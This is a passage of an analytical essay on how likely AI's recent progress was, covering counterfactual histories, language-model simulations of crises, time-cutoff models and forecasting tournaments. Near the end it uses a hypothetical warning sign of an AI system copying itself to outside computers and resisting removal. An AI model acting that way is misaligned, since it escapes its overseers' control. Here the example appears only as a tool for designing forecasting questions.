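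The story makes more than one change to history. Its fast ending depends partly on a large supply of chips, which exists because ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, licensed its technology to other companies. The licensing has little to do with whether anyone worried about AI. The story therefore breaks Tetlock and Belkin's minimal-rewrite rule, and we can't tell how much of the acceleration comes from the absence of a safety movement.

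We can check some of the story's numbers. In the story, training a model the size of GPT-4 costs a few million dollars in 2026, instead of a hundred million or more. A drop from $100 million to $5 million is twentyfold. If a dollar bought 40% more computing each year, the cost would fall only about fourfold in the four years after GPT-4's actual training in 2022. Better methods or the extra chips would have to account for the remaining factor of five, although the story has fewer people working on those methods.

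One reader expected a world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom to look much more like ours, with AI perhaps six months to a year behind by 2025. The reader argued that thinking machines were already a common topic in philosophy classes and films, and that many engineers were trying to build them. The author replied that people too easily assume technology is predetermined, and gave the example of solar power, which languished for decades despite being available.

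Historical evidence could narrow this disagreement. DeepMind's founders, for example, met their early investor Peter Thiel through a conference that Yudkowsky had helped start. Letters and investors' records from 2010 might show whether anyone else was ready to fund them. Even without such evidence, a story like this can reveal a danger worth preparing for, as a downward counterfactual can. Here the danger is a long quiet period in which computing gets cheaper and nobody works on safeguards.

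### How many Earths?

One question on an internet forum concerns every possible future of human civilisation from the invention of fire, each followed until it first risks building superintelligent AI. The question is about the ratio between futures that look vaguely like Earth and those that look vaguely like dath ilan, a fictional world whose people coordinate much better than we do. The suggested answers include 1:1, 100:1 and 1,000,000:1.

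The question sounds numerical, but it leaves most of the necessary quantities undefined:

- The starting point. People learned to use fire over a very long period, and "the invention of fire" fits countless different states of the world.
- The weights. Each kind of future needs a probability, and the question gives none.
- The stopping point. A world might first be "at risk" when it invents computers, or only when a company starts a particular training run.
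- The categories. A world with strong international institutions and frequent wars could count as either kind, or neither.

The stopping point also affects the categories. In the fiction, dath ilan restructured its whole society after recognising the danger, so a snapshot from just before then might miss what made it different. When someone pointed this out, the questioner said he meant the traits that made such a response possible. This is clearer, but we would need to know which traits those are.

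The question also excludes every future in which humanity dies out early or never invents computers. A ratio of 100:1 could mean that 50% of all futures resemble Earth and 0.5% resemble dath ilan, or that both kinds are extremely rare.

One respondent thought the well-coordinated worlds were probably much rarer, but gave a wide range of ratios and an overall figure of about 10%. These answers can be consistent. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the ratio is a million to one and a 10% chance that it is one to one, and that the two kinds of world together are equally common in either case. A world drawn at random from the two kinds then still has about a 5% chance of being well coordinated. Nearly all of that 5% comes from the possibility that our own early history was strange.

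Real cases could help answer a narrower question, such as how often governments have agreed to hold back a profitable technology and then done so.

### Language models in the roles of leaders

Language models have made it cheap to generate whole histories. *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023) uses them to play countries in the world wars and replaces the real triggers with invented ones. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) argues that researchers can now observe a distribution of outcomes at reasonable cost, even for events much less important than a war.

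The Cuban missile crisis is a popular test case. Jansen and Pehlke (2025), in *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*, simulated it 60 times. Language models playing the two sides took turns proposing actions, up to four moves in all, and another model scored the endings. A program then found the path that the two sides would follow if each chose its best move and expected the other to do the same.

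In 56 of the 60 runs (93%), that path led to de-escalation. The earlier steps matched history less often. Of the 43 runs with four moves, 53% matched the historical first step, 44% the second and 35% the third, but all matched the last.

The 93% is not an estimate of the chance of peace in 1962. In the program, both sides calculate carefully, so it leaves out the kind of danger that arose on the submarine B-59, where an exhausted captain may have misread a signal. The language models were also trained on accounts of how the crisis ended, and Jansen and Pehlke report no test of how much that affected the result.

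Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *From Script to Stage*, simulated the same crisis over 13 days and also got a peaceful ending. But their system inserts a "correction event" whenever the simulation departs from the storyline, and they kept adjusting its inputs in response to its results. Such a system can reproduce the historical outcome even if that outcome was unlikely.

With a consistently hardline Kennedy, the simulation ended in limited fighting. The simulated decisions were also scored on how closely they resembled the real ones. The peaceful version scored 53.5 on one measure and 72.5 on another, while the version with fighting scored 50.9 and 66.3. The scores differ little even though only one version avoided combat, so they are weak evidence that the simulation is accurate.

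In another experiment, Guo and colleagues ran a scenario with all 243 combinations of settings, then with a selection of 27. They reported a 7.8% probability of total war for the full set, which corresponds to 19 of the 243 combinations, and 11.1% for the smaller set, or 3 of 27. Such proportions are easily mistaken for probabilities, but they give every combination the same weight, however unlikely it would be in reality.

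Small changes to the rules can also reverse the results. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) puts language models in charge of two fictional nuclear powers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games, but it won 75% of those with a deadline and twice escalated to strategic nuclear war. To estimate how often such crises end in war, we would first need to know how often real leaders face similar deadlines.

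*Bias Cascade* (2026) reviews two further problems. A simulation can reach the right outcome through the wrong mechanism, and it can match people's average response but show too little variation between individuals. The second problem is especially harmful when simulations are used to judge how unusual our history is.

### Keeping the ending out of the simulation

A historical simulation can also go wrong if the actors already know what happened. The simplest precaution, telling a language model to ignore everything after a certain date, often fails. In one test without special instructions, *ExAnte* (2025) found that 86.56% of GPT-4o's answers relied on later knowledge.

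The wording of the prompt also matters. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) reports that "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" works better than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", although the two should have the same effect. In *TEMPO*, Zhang (2026) trained models to stay within the cutoff and reduced leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. That could be good enough for a single answer, but a simulation requires many. If each of 50 steps has an independent 2% chance of a leak, 64% of runs will contain at least one leak. If the chance is 0.6%, 26% of runs will.

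Training a model only on old text is safer. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a language model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), trained on English text from before 1931. They gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured the probability it assigned to the wording. It assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1930, especially events of the 1950s and 1960s.

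Training a language model on old text can also help it represent the past. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models do this, and the basic version of talkie did best when researchers scored models by the probability they gave to authentic answers. Models trained mainly on recent text sometimes did worse than chance on this kind of test because they gave modern phrasing a higher probability than the real historical wording.

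Some later knowledge still got into talkie. It can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, and an earlier version could list laws from Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. Such knowledge can enter the training text through books with the wrong date in a library catalogue or modern introductions to old texts. Levine and colleagues also used recent Claude models to help train talkie for conversation, which they say inevitably affects its behaviour.

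Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to prevent such leaks. They trained TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters, on text from 1700 to 1913. For its conversational training, they accepted only answers built from words in old documents, apart from a short list of common words such as "the". They then asked it and several other historical models about 1,744 events from before and after their cutoffs. These are the results for the conversational versions when an answer did not need to give the right year:

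| Model | Events before the cutoff recalled | Events after the cutoff recalled |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM (larger conversational training set) | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The low figures in the last column partly reflect the models' poor recall. TypewriterLM failed to describe about four in five events that its training data should have covered, so the data could also have included many later events that it could not describe. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running publications. The library data dated each volume by the year its series began, so later volumes passed the filter.

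Models trained only on data from before an event can also show how much a modern model has memorized about it. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, asked models about past economic growth and gave them only a date. Models whose training data ended before the outcome still scored up to 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5, because dates and eras are themselves clues. Most modern models scored higher on the same questions, and that difference is the evidence of memorization.

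For AI, we would want actors with no information from after January 2012. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with yearly cutoffs between 2000 and 2024, but the largest has only four billion parameters, less than a third as many as talkie. It would probably simulate the head of a laboratory poorly.

### What a simulated history of AI would need

Suppose a simulation reran history many times from January 2012 to estimate how often AI would have advanced at least as far as it has now. It would need a list of the facts that stay fixed and a probability for each way the others could vary. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) recommends that researchers state the conditions under which their conclusions hold. Here, the most important condition would be the starting point.

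A simulation of alternative histories of AI would also need to keep some technical facts fixed. Which neural networks learn well, and how much they improve with more computing, is the same in every history, and researchers can measure some of this today. The simulated scientists should not know the results in advance, but their experiments must produce the same results as they would in reality. Otherwise, AI could advance quickly in a simulation because of a design that would never have worked.

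The timing of ideas and investment is harder to simulate, because no equation predicts when someone will think of the transformer or how much money a disappointing product will attract. We would have to check the simulated behaviour against real behaviour. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes one way to do this, called pattern-oriented modelling, in which a simulation has to reproduce several observed patterns at once. Many wrong models can match a single curve of AI progress, but far fewer would also match the growth in spending, the lag between laboratories and the number of researchers who reached the same idea independently, especially if the modellers had not seen some of those data while building the simulation.

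A simulation could pass these tests and still get the variation between histories wrong, because all the data come from one history. To test the variation, we need processes that really ran more than once. For example, researchers could simulate the visitors to Music Lab and check whether the same song can come first in one world and fortieth in another. If the simulated worlds agreed much more than the real ones did, we should not trust the same kind of simulated actors to show how much the history of AI could have varied. Passing this test would not prove that the actors are reliable for that purpose, because choosing songs is much simpler than running a laboratory.

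The result should also hold under reasonable changes to the simulation. If 5% of 10,000 runs reached today's level of AI, the sampling error would be less than half a percentage point. But if a different language model playing the same roles gave 40%, our uncertainty would span at least 5% to 40%, and another million runs of either version would not reduce it. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a system for simulating societies, calls its comparisons between alternative histories "simulation-internal contrasts" because there is no real counterfactual to check them against.

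Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe by simulation would be even harder. Climate scientists can compare simulated heatwaves with real ones, and a simulation of AI's pace could at least start from measured progress. Without a real AI catastrophe for comparison, the share of simulated runs that end in disaster would depend mainly on how easily the modellers let failures spread.

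## Forecasts made before the outcome was known

Anyone who simulates the history of AI today already knows how it turned out. A dated forecast avoids this problem. Someone who writes down in July 2022 how likely each possible test score is for June 2023 assigns probabilities to the histories that could follow from then. Students in Fischhoff's experiments rated an outcome as more probable when they knew it had happened, but nobody can adjust a published forecast that way. The probabilities are still only beliefs, and the real chances may have been different.

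### Measuring surprise

We can measure how surprising an outcome was by its position in the earlier forecast:

position = probability the forecaster gave to results lower than the real one

A position of 50% means the result matched the forecaster's median. A position of 95% means the forecaster gave only a 5% chance to a result that high. One such result proves little, because it should happen to a good forecaster one time in twenty. Over many independent questions, a good forecaster's positions spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If most are near 100%, the forecasts were too low. For yes-or-no questions, we can instead use the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

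In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who compiled the list of historical catastrophes, paid forecasters on the site Hypermind to predict AI test scores. They expected a score of 12.7% by mid-2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The actual score was 50.3%, far into the upper tail of their distribution. Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the result on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, fell at the 66th, so neither was surprising. The Hypermind forecasts for MMLU were again far too low, even though the forecasters could update them for a month after he made his.

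Many surveys publish only the median forecast, from which we can tell whether a result was higher than expected but not how surprising it was. How surprising it was also depends on whether we use one expert's distribution or everyone's combined. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. The combined distribution is then about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's. If both are bell-shaped with the same centre, and a typical expert gives a 2.3% chance that the result will exceed some value, the combined distribution gives a chance of about 8%.

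### What the tournaments found

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons, and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute staff report that participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred:

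| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about two climate technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. So the forecasters did not underestimate technology in general. AI did better relative to 2022 expectations than these two technologies did, although two are too few to represent all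 the others.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions asked about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Still, the results suggest that an outcome can surprise a group of well-informed people without departing much from a trend they could have extended.

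The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. One question was about LiveCodeBench Pro, a changing collection of competitive programming problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the 2025 paper that introduced the collection, reported that the best model solved none of the hard problems. In late 2025, the median expert on the panel expected a best score of 14% on the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that soon after the survey closed on 20 December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025.

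That is a large miss, but the test was small. A reader commented under the institute's post that GPT-5.2 solved five of 15 problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve at least five of 15 about one time in twenty. The question also resolves to the best score achieved, so a later, lower score on new problems can't offset a lucky result.

Forecasts of time horizons were also low compared with the recent trend. The panel's survey of April and May 2026 collected forecasts of the best time horizon at an 80% success rate at the end of the year. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos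 model with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already above the public's forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

To get from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year, the horizon would have had to double about every 216 days. This is close to METR's doubling time of 196 days since 2019. If the panel had expected the 89-day doubling seen since 2024 to continue, it would have predicted about 11 hours. METR measured both trends on the 50% horizon, so the comparison is rough. The panel's forecasts make sense if its members expected the recent acceleration to fade.

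One panel member, the writer Benjamin Todd, says he made roughly this mistake in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) assesses his own and other people's forecasts as of October 2026. In August 2025 he had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 94% in September 2026. He gives a LiveCodeBench Pro score of 53% for the end of 2025, higher than the institute's 33%, perhaps because the two figures come from different sets of problems.

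The largest gap Todd reports is in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions each with a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. An AI system appears to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take years. The panel that Murphy and colleagues describe was closer. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

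### Forecasts that were too fast

Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes in detail a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman in 2027. It includes many figures that readers could later check.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in 2025 was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they added that newer data suggested about 75%. At 65%, a change that takes a year in the scenario would take about 18 months in reality, and at 75% it would take 16 months.

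The overall figure combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as predicted by the model the forecasters had meant to use, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they published, which contained an error.

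Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo considered this a worse measure and did not choose it, even though it was the most favorable to their own scenario.

Progress slower than *AI 2027* described was not necessarily a surprise to its writers. They explained in a later note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, but that their median dates were somewhat later. This implies that they saw a more than 50% chance of events moving more slowly than in the scenario.

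Since then, they have moved their forecasts earlier. One forecast is for when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because time horizons had grown faster than expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again.

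In Steinhardt's comparison, the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus predicted test scores about as well as he did and better than the tournament's experts and superforecasters. But the crowd's median date for the first "weakly general" AI system has moved later. To qualify, a single system must hold a convincing conversation, solve language puzzles, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. If AI improves quickly at three of these and nobody builds or tests a system that does all four, the date still moves later.

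A later date does not always mean the earlier forecast was wrong. If an event has the same chance of happening every month, its median date stays the same distance away, so each year without the event moves that date a year later. To judge the earlier Metaculus forecasts, we would need to know what probability they gave to the event happening in the years that have since passed.

### Whose forecast to use

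The same year of progress can surprise one group and not another. In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast how AI would develop in 2025. They had mostly come to the survey through social media and a newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

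| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

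These forecasters expected very fast progress on the tests and were roughly right, though their forecasts were too low on Cybench and OSWorld and too high on SWE-bench. Some also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On RE-Bench and SWE-bench, about 87% of those ranges contained the result.

For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the result. Part of the error came from the survey's out-of-date starting figure, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. By the time Todd was writing, revenue had also exceeded the figure in the *AI 2027* scenario, which has the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was at around $65 billion that month.

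AI has progressed much faster than the superforecasters predicted. The test results for 2025 were close to the median forecasts in the AI Digest survey, and progress on most measures was slower than *AI 2027* predicted. If we choose which forecasters to use for comparison after seeing the results, we can reach almost any verdict on whether progress was unusually fast. It is better to choose them by their past accuracy, but the people who expect AI to transform the world soon have not clearly been more accurate. In the AI Digest survey, those who expected machines to outperform people by 2030 predicted the AI test results no more accurately than the rest.

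### Ten surprises or one

If the beaten forecasts on Todd's list share a cause, they are weaker evidence than their number suggests, closer to one surprise than to ten. For example, a better way to train language models raises scores in mathematics, programming and cybersecurity together, and more powerful AI attracts more revenue. Epoch AI notes that the scores in the AI Digest survey are strongly correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of ability.

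Multiplying the four probabilities that superforecasters gave to the AI results in the 2022 tournament gives a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. That calculation is correct only if the four questions are independent. If one general advance would produce all four results, the chance of the combination could be as high as the smallest of the four probabilities, 2.3%. We therefore can't work out from the separate forecasts how unlikely the forecasters thought the combination was.

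A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much ten related results are worth. If the forecast errors on *n* questions all vary by the same amount and each pair has correlation *ρ*, their average is about as informative as this many independent errors:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten questions with a hypothetical correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent questions. Even with a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to fewer than three. Forecasters can avoid this problem by asking about things with different causes, such as the number of hospitals that use AI to read scans, or by repeating the same question over many years. They could also publish the probability that several results occur together.

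### Surprise is different from rarity

A single surprise, even a well-documented one, has two possible explanations. The forecasters may have understood the process and events took an unlikely course, or they may have misunderstood it, so that most of the ways events could have gone from that date would have surprised them.

A large surprise is usually evidence that the forecast was wrong. Suppose a result falls in the top 5% of a panel's forecast. A result that high had a 5% probability if the panel was right about the chances and, say, a 50% probability if the panel was too pessimistic. The likelihood ratio is then ten to one in favour of pessimism, so someone who initially saw a 20% chance that the panel was too pessimistic should raise it to about 71%.

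Repeated errors in the same direction strengthen this conclusion, even allowing for shared causes. If progress had been due to luck, we would expect some years to fall short of forecasts. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament at first gave a 95% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. That July, Google's Minerva model raised the record from 7% to 50%, and by June 2023 the record was 69.6%. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers improved their calibration in the second year of Steinhardt's experiment, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

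A forecaster can also be surprised by something that has already happened. One participant in the tournament wrote under Steinhardt's post that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result many months before the public. Other people were still assigning a probability to that high score. They were surprised partly because OpenAI had kept the result secret, and they would have been just as surprised if every possible history from that date had contained the same score.

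The width of a forecast does not measure how much the possible histories vary. A forecaster might be certain that a test score will be close to 20% if larger models stop improving and close to 80% if they keep improving, and think the two equally likely. Their forecast would cover a wide range. But if larger models keep improving for reasons already fixed by the mathematics of neural networks, a score near 80% was almost inevitable.

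An accurate forecast doesn't show that our history is common, either. The people who forecast 2025 well already knew about the transformer, ChatGPT and the first reasoning models. Their success, like the close race between laboratories, suggests that progress was fairly ordinary given a recent starting point, but not that this progress was already likely in January 2012.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

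Forecasts of catastrophe vary much more than forecasts of test scores. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others, so their track record gives us no reason to prefer either figure.

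Waiting will not help much either. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, the likelihood ratio will favour the sceptics by only 1.25 to one, because the concerned group gave that outcome an 80% chance and the sceptics gave it 99.88%. Someone who had thought the two groups equally credible would end up 56% confident in the sceptics after three-quarters of a century. As in the quiet-years calculation, we would learn even less from the next few years alone. A catastrophe would favour the concerned group by more than 160 to one, but it might leave nobody alive to compare the forecasts.

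The project therefore had participants look for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers were expected to change their views the most. A made-up example shows how either answer to such a question can be more informative than decades without a catastrophe. Suppose the concerned group gives a 60% chance that some warning sign will appear by 2030, such as an AI system that copies itself to outside computers and resists removal, and the sceptics give it 10%. If the sign appears, the evidence favours the concerned group by six to one. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the sceptics by 2.25 to one.

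However, this tests only part of each group's view. A sceptic could be wrong about the warning sign but right that people would contain the system before it did much harm. Even a forecaster who predicted every warning sign correctly could misjudge the chance of escalation, which is also the problem with near misses.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, because nobody can have a track record of predicting something that has never happened, such as AGI.

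It is hard to write such questions about danger. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The fourth question, about persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework. But the ratings measure what a model could help someone do, and a model can have a high rating for years without anyone using it to cause a disaster.

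The 2022 tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. A few concern real harm, such as whether nuclear weapons will have caused significant casualties and how many international health emergencies will have killed at least 10,000 people. Both groups expected about two such emergencies, so the count will show whether they judged that danger well, but it will do little to settle whether 20% or 0.12% is the better forecast for AI.
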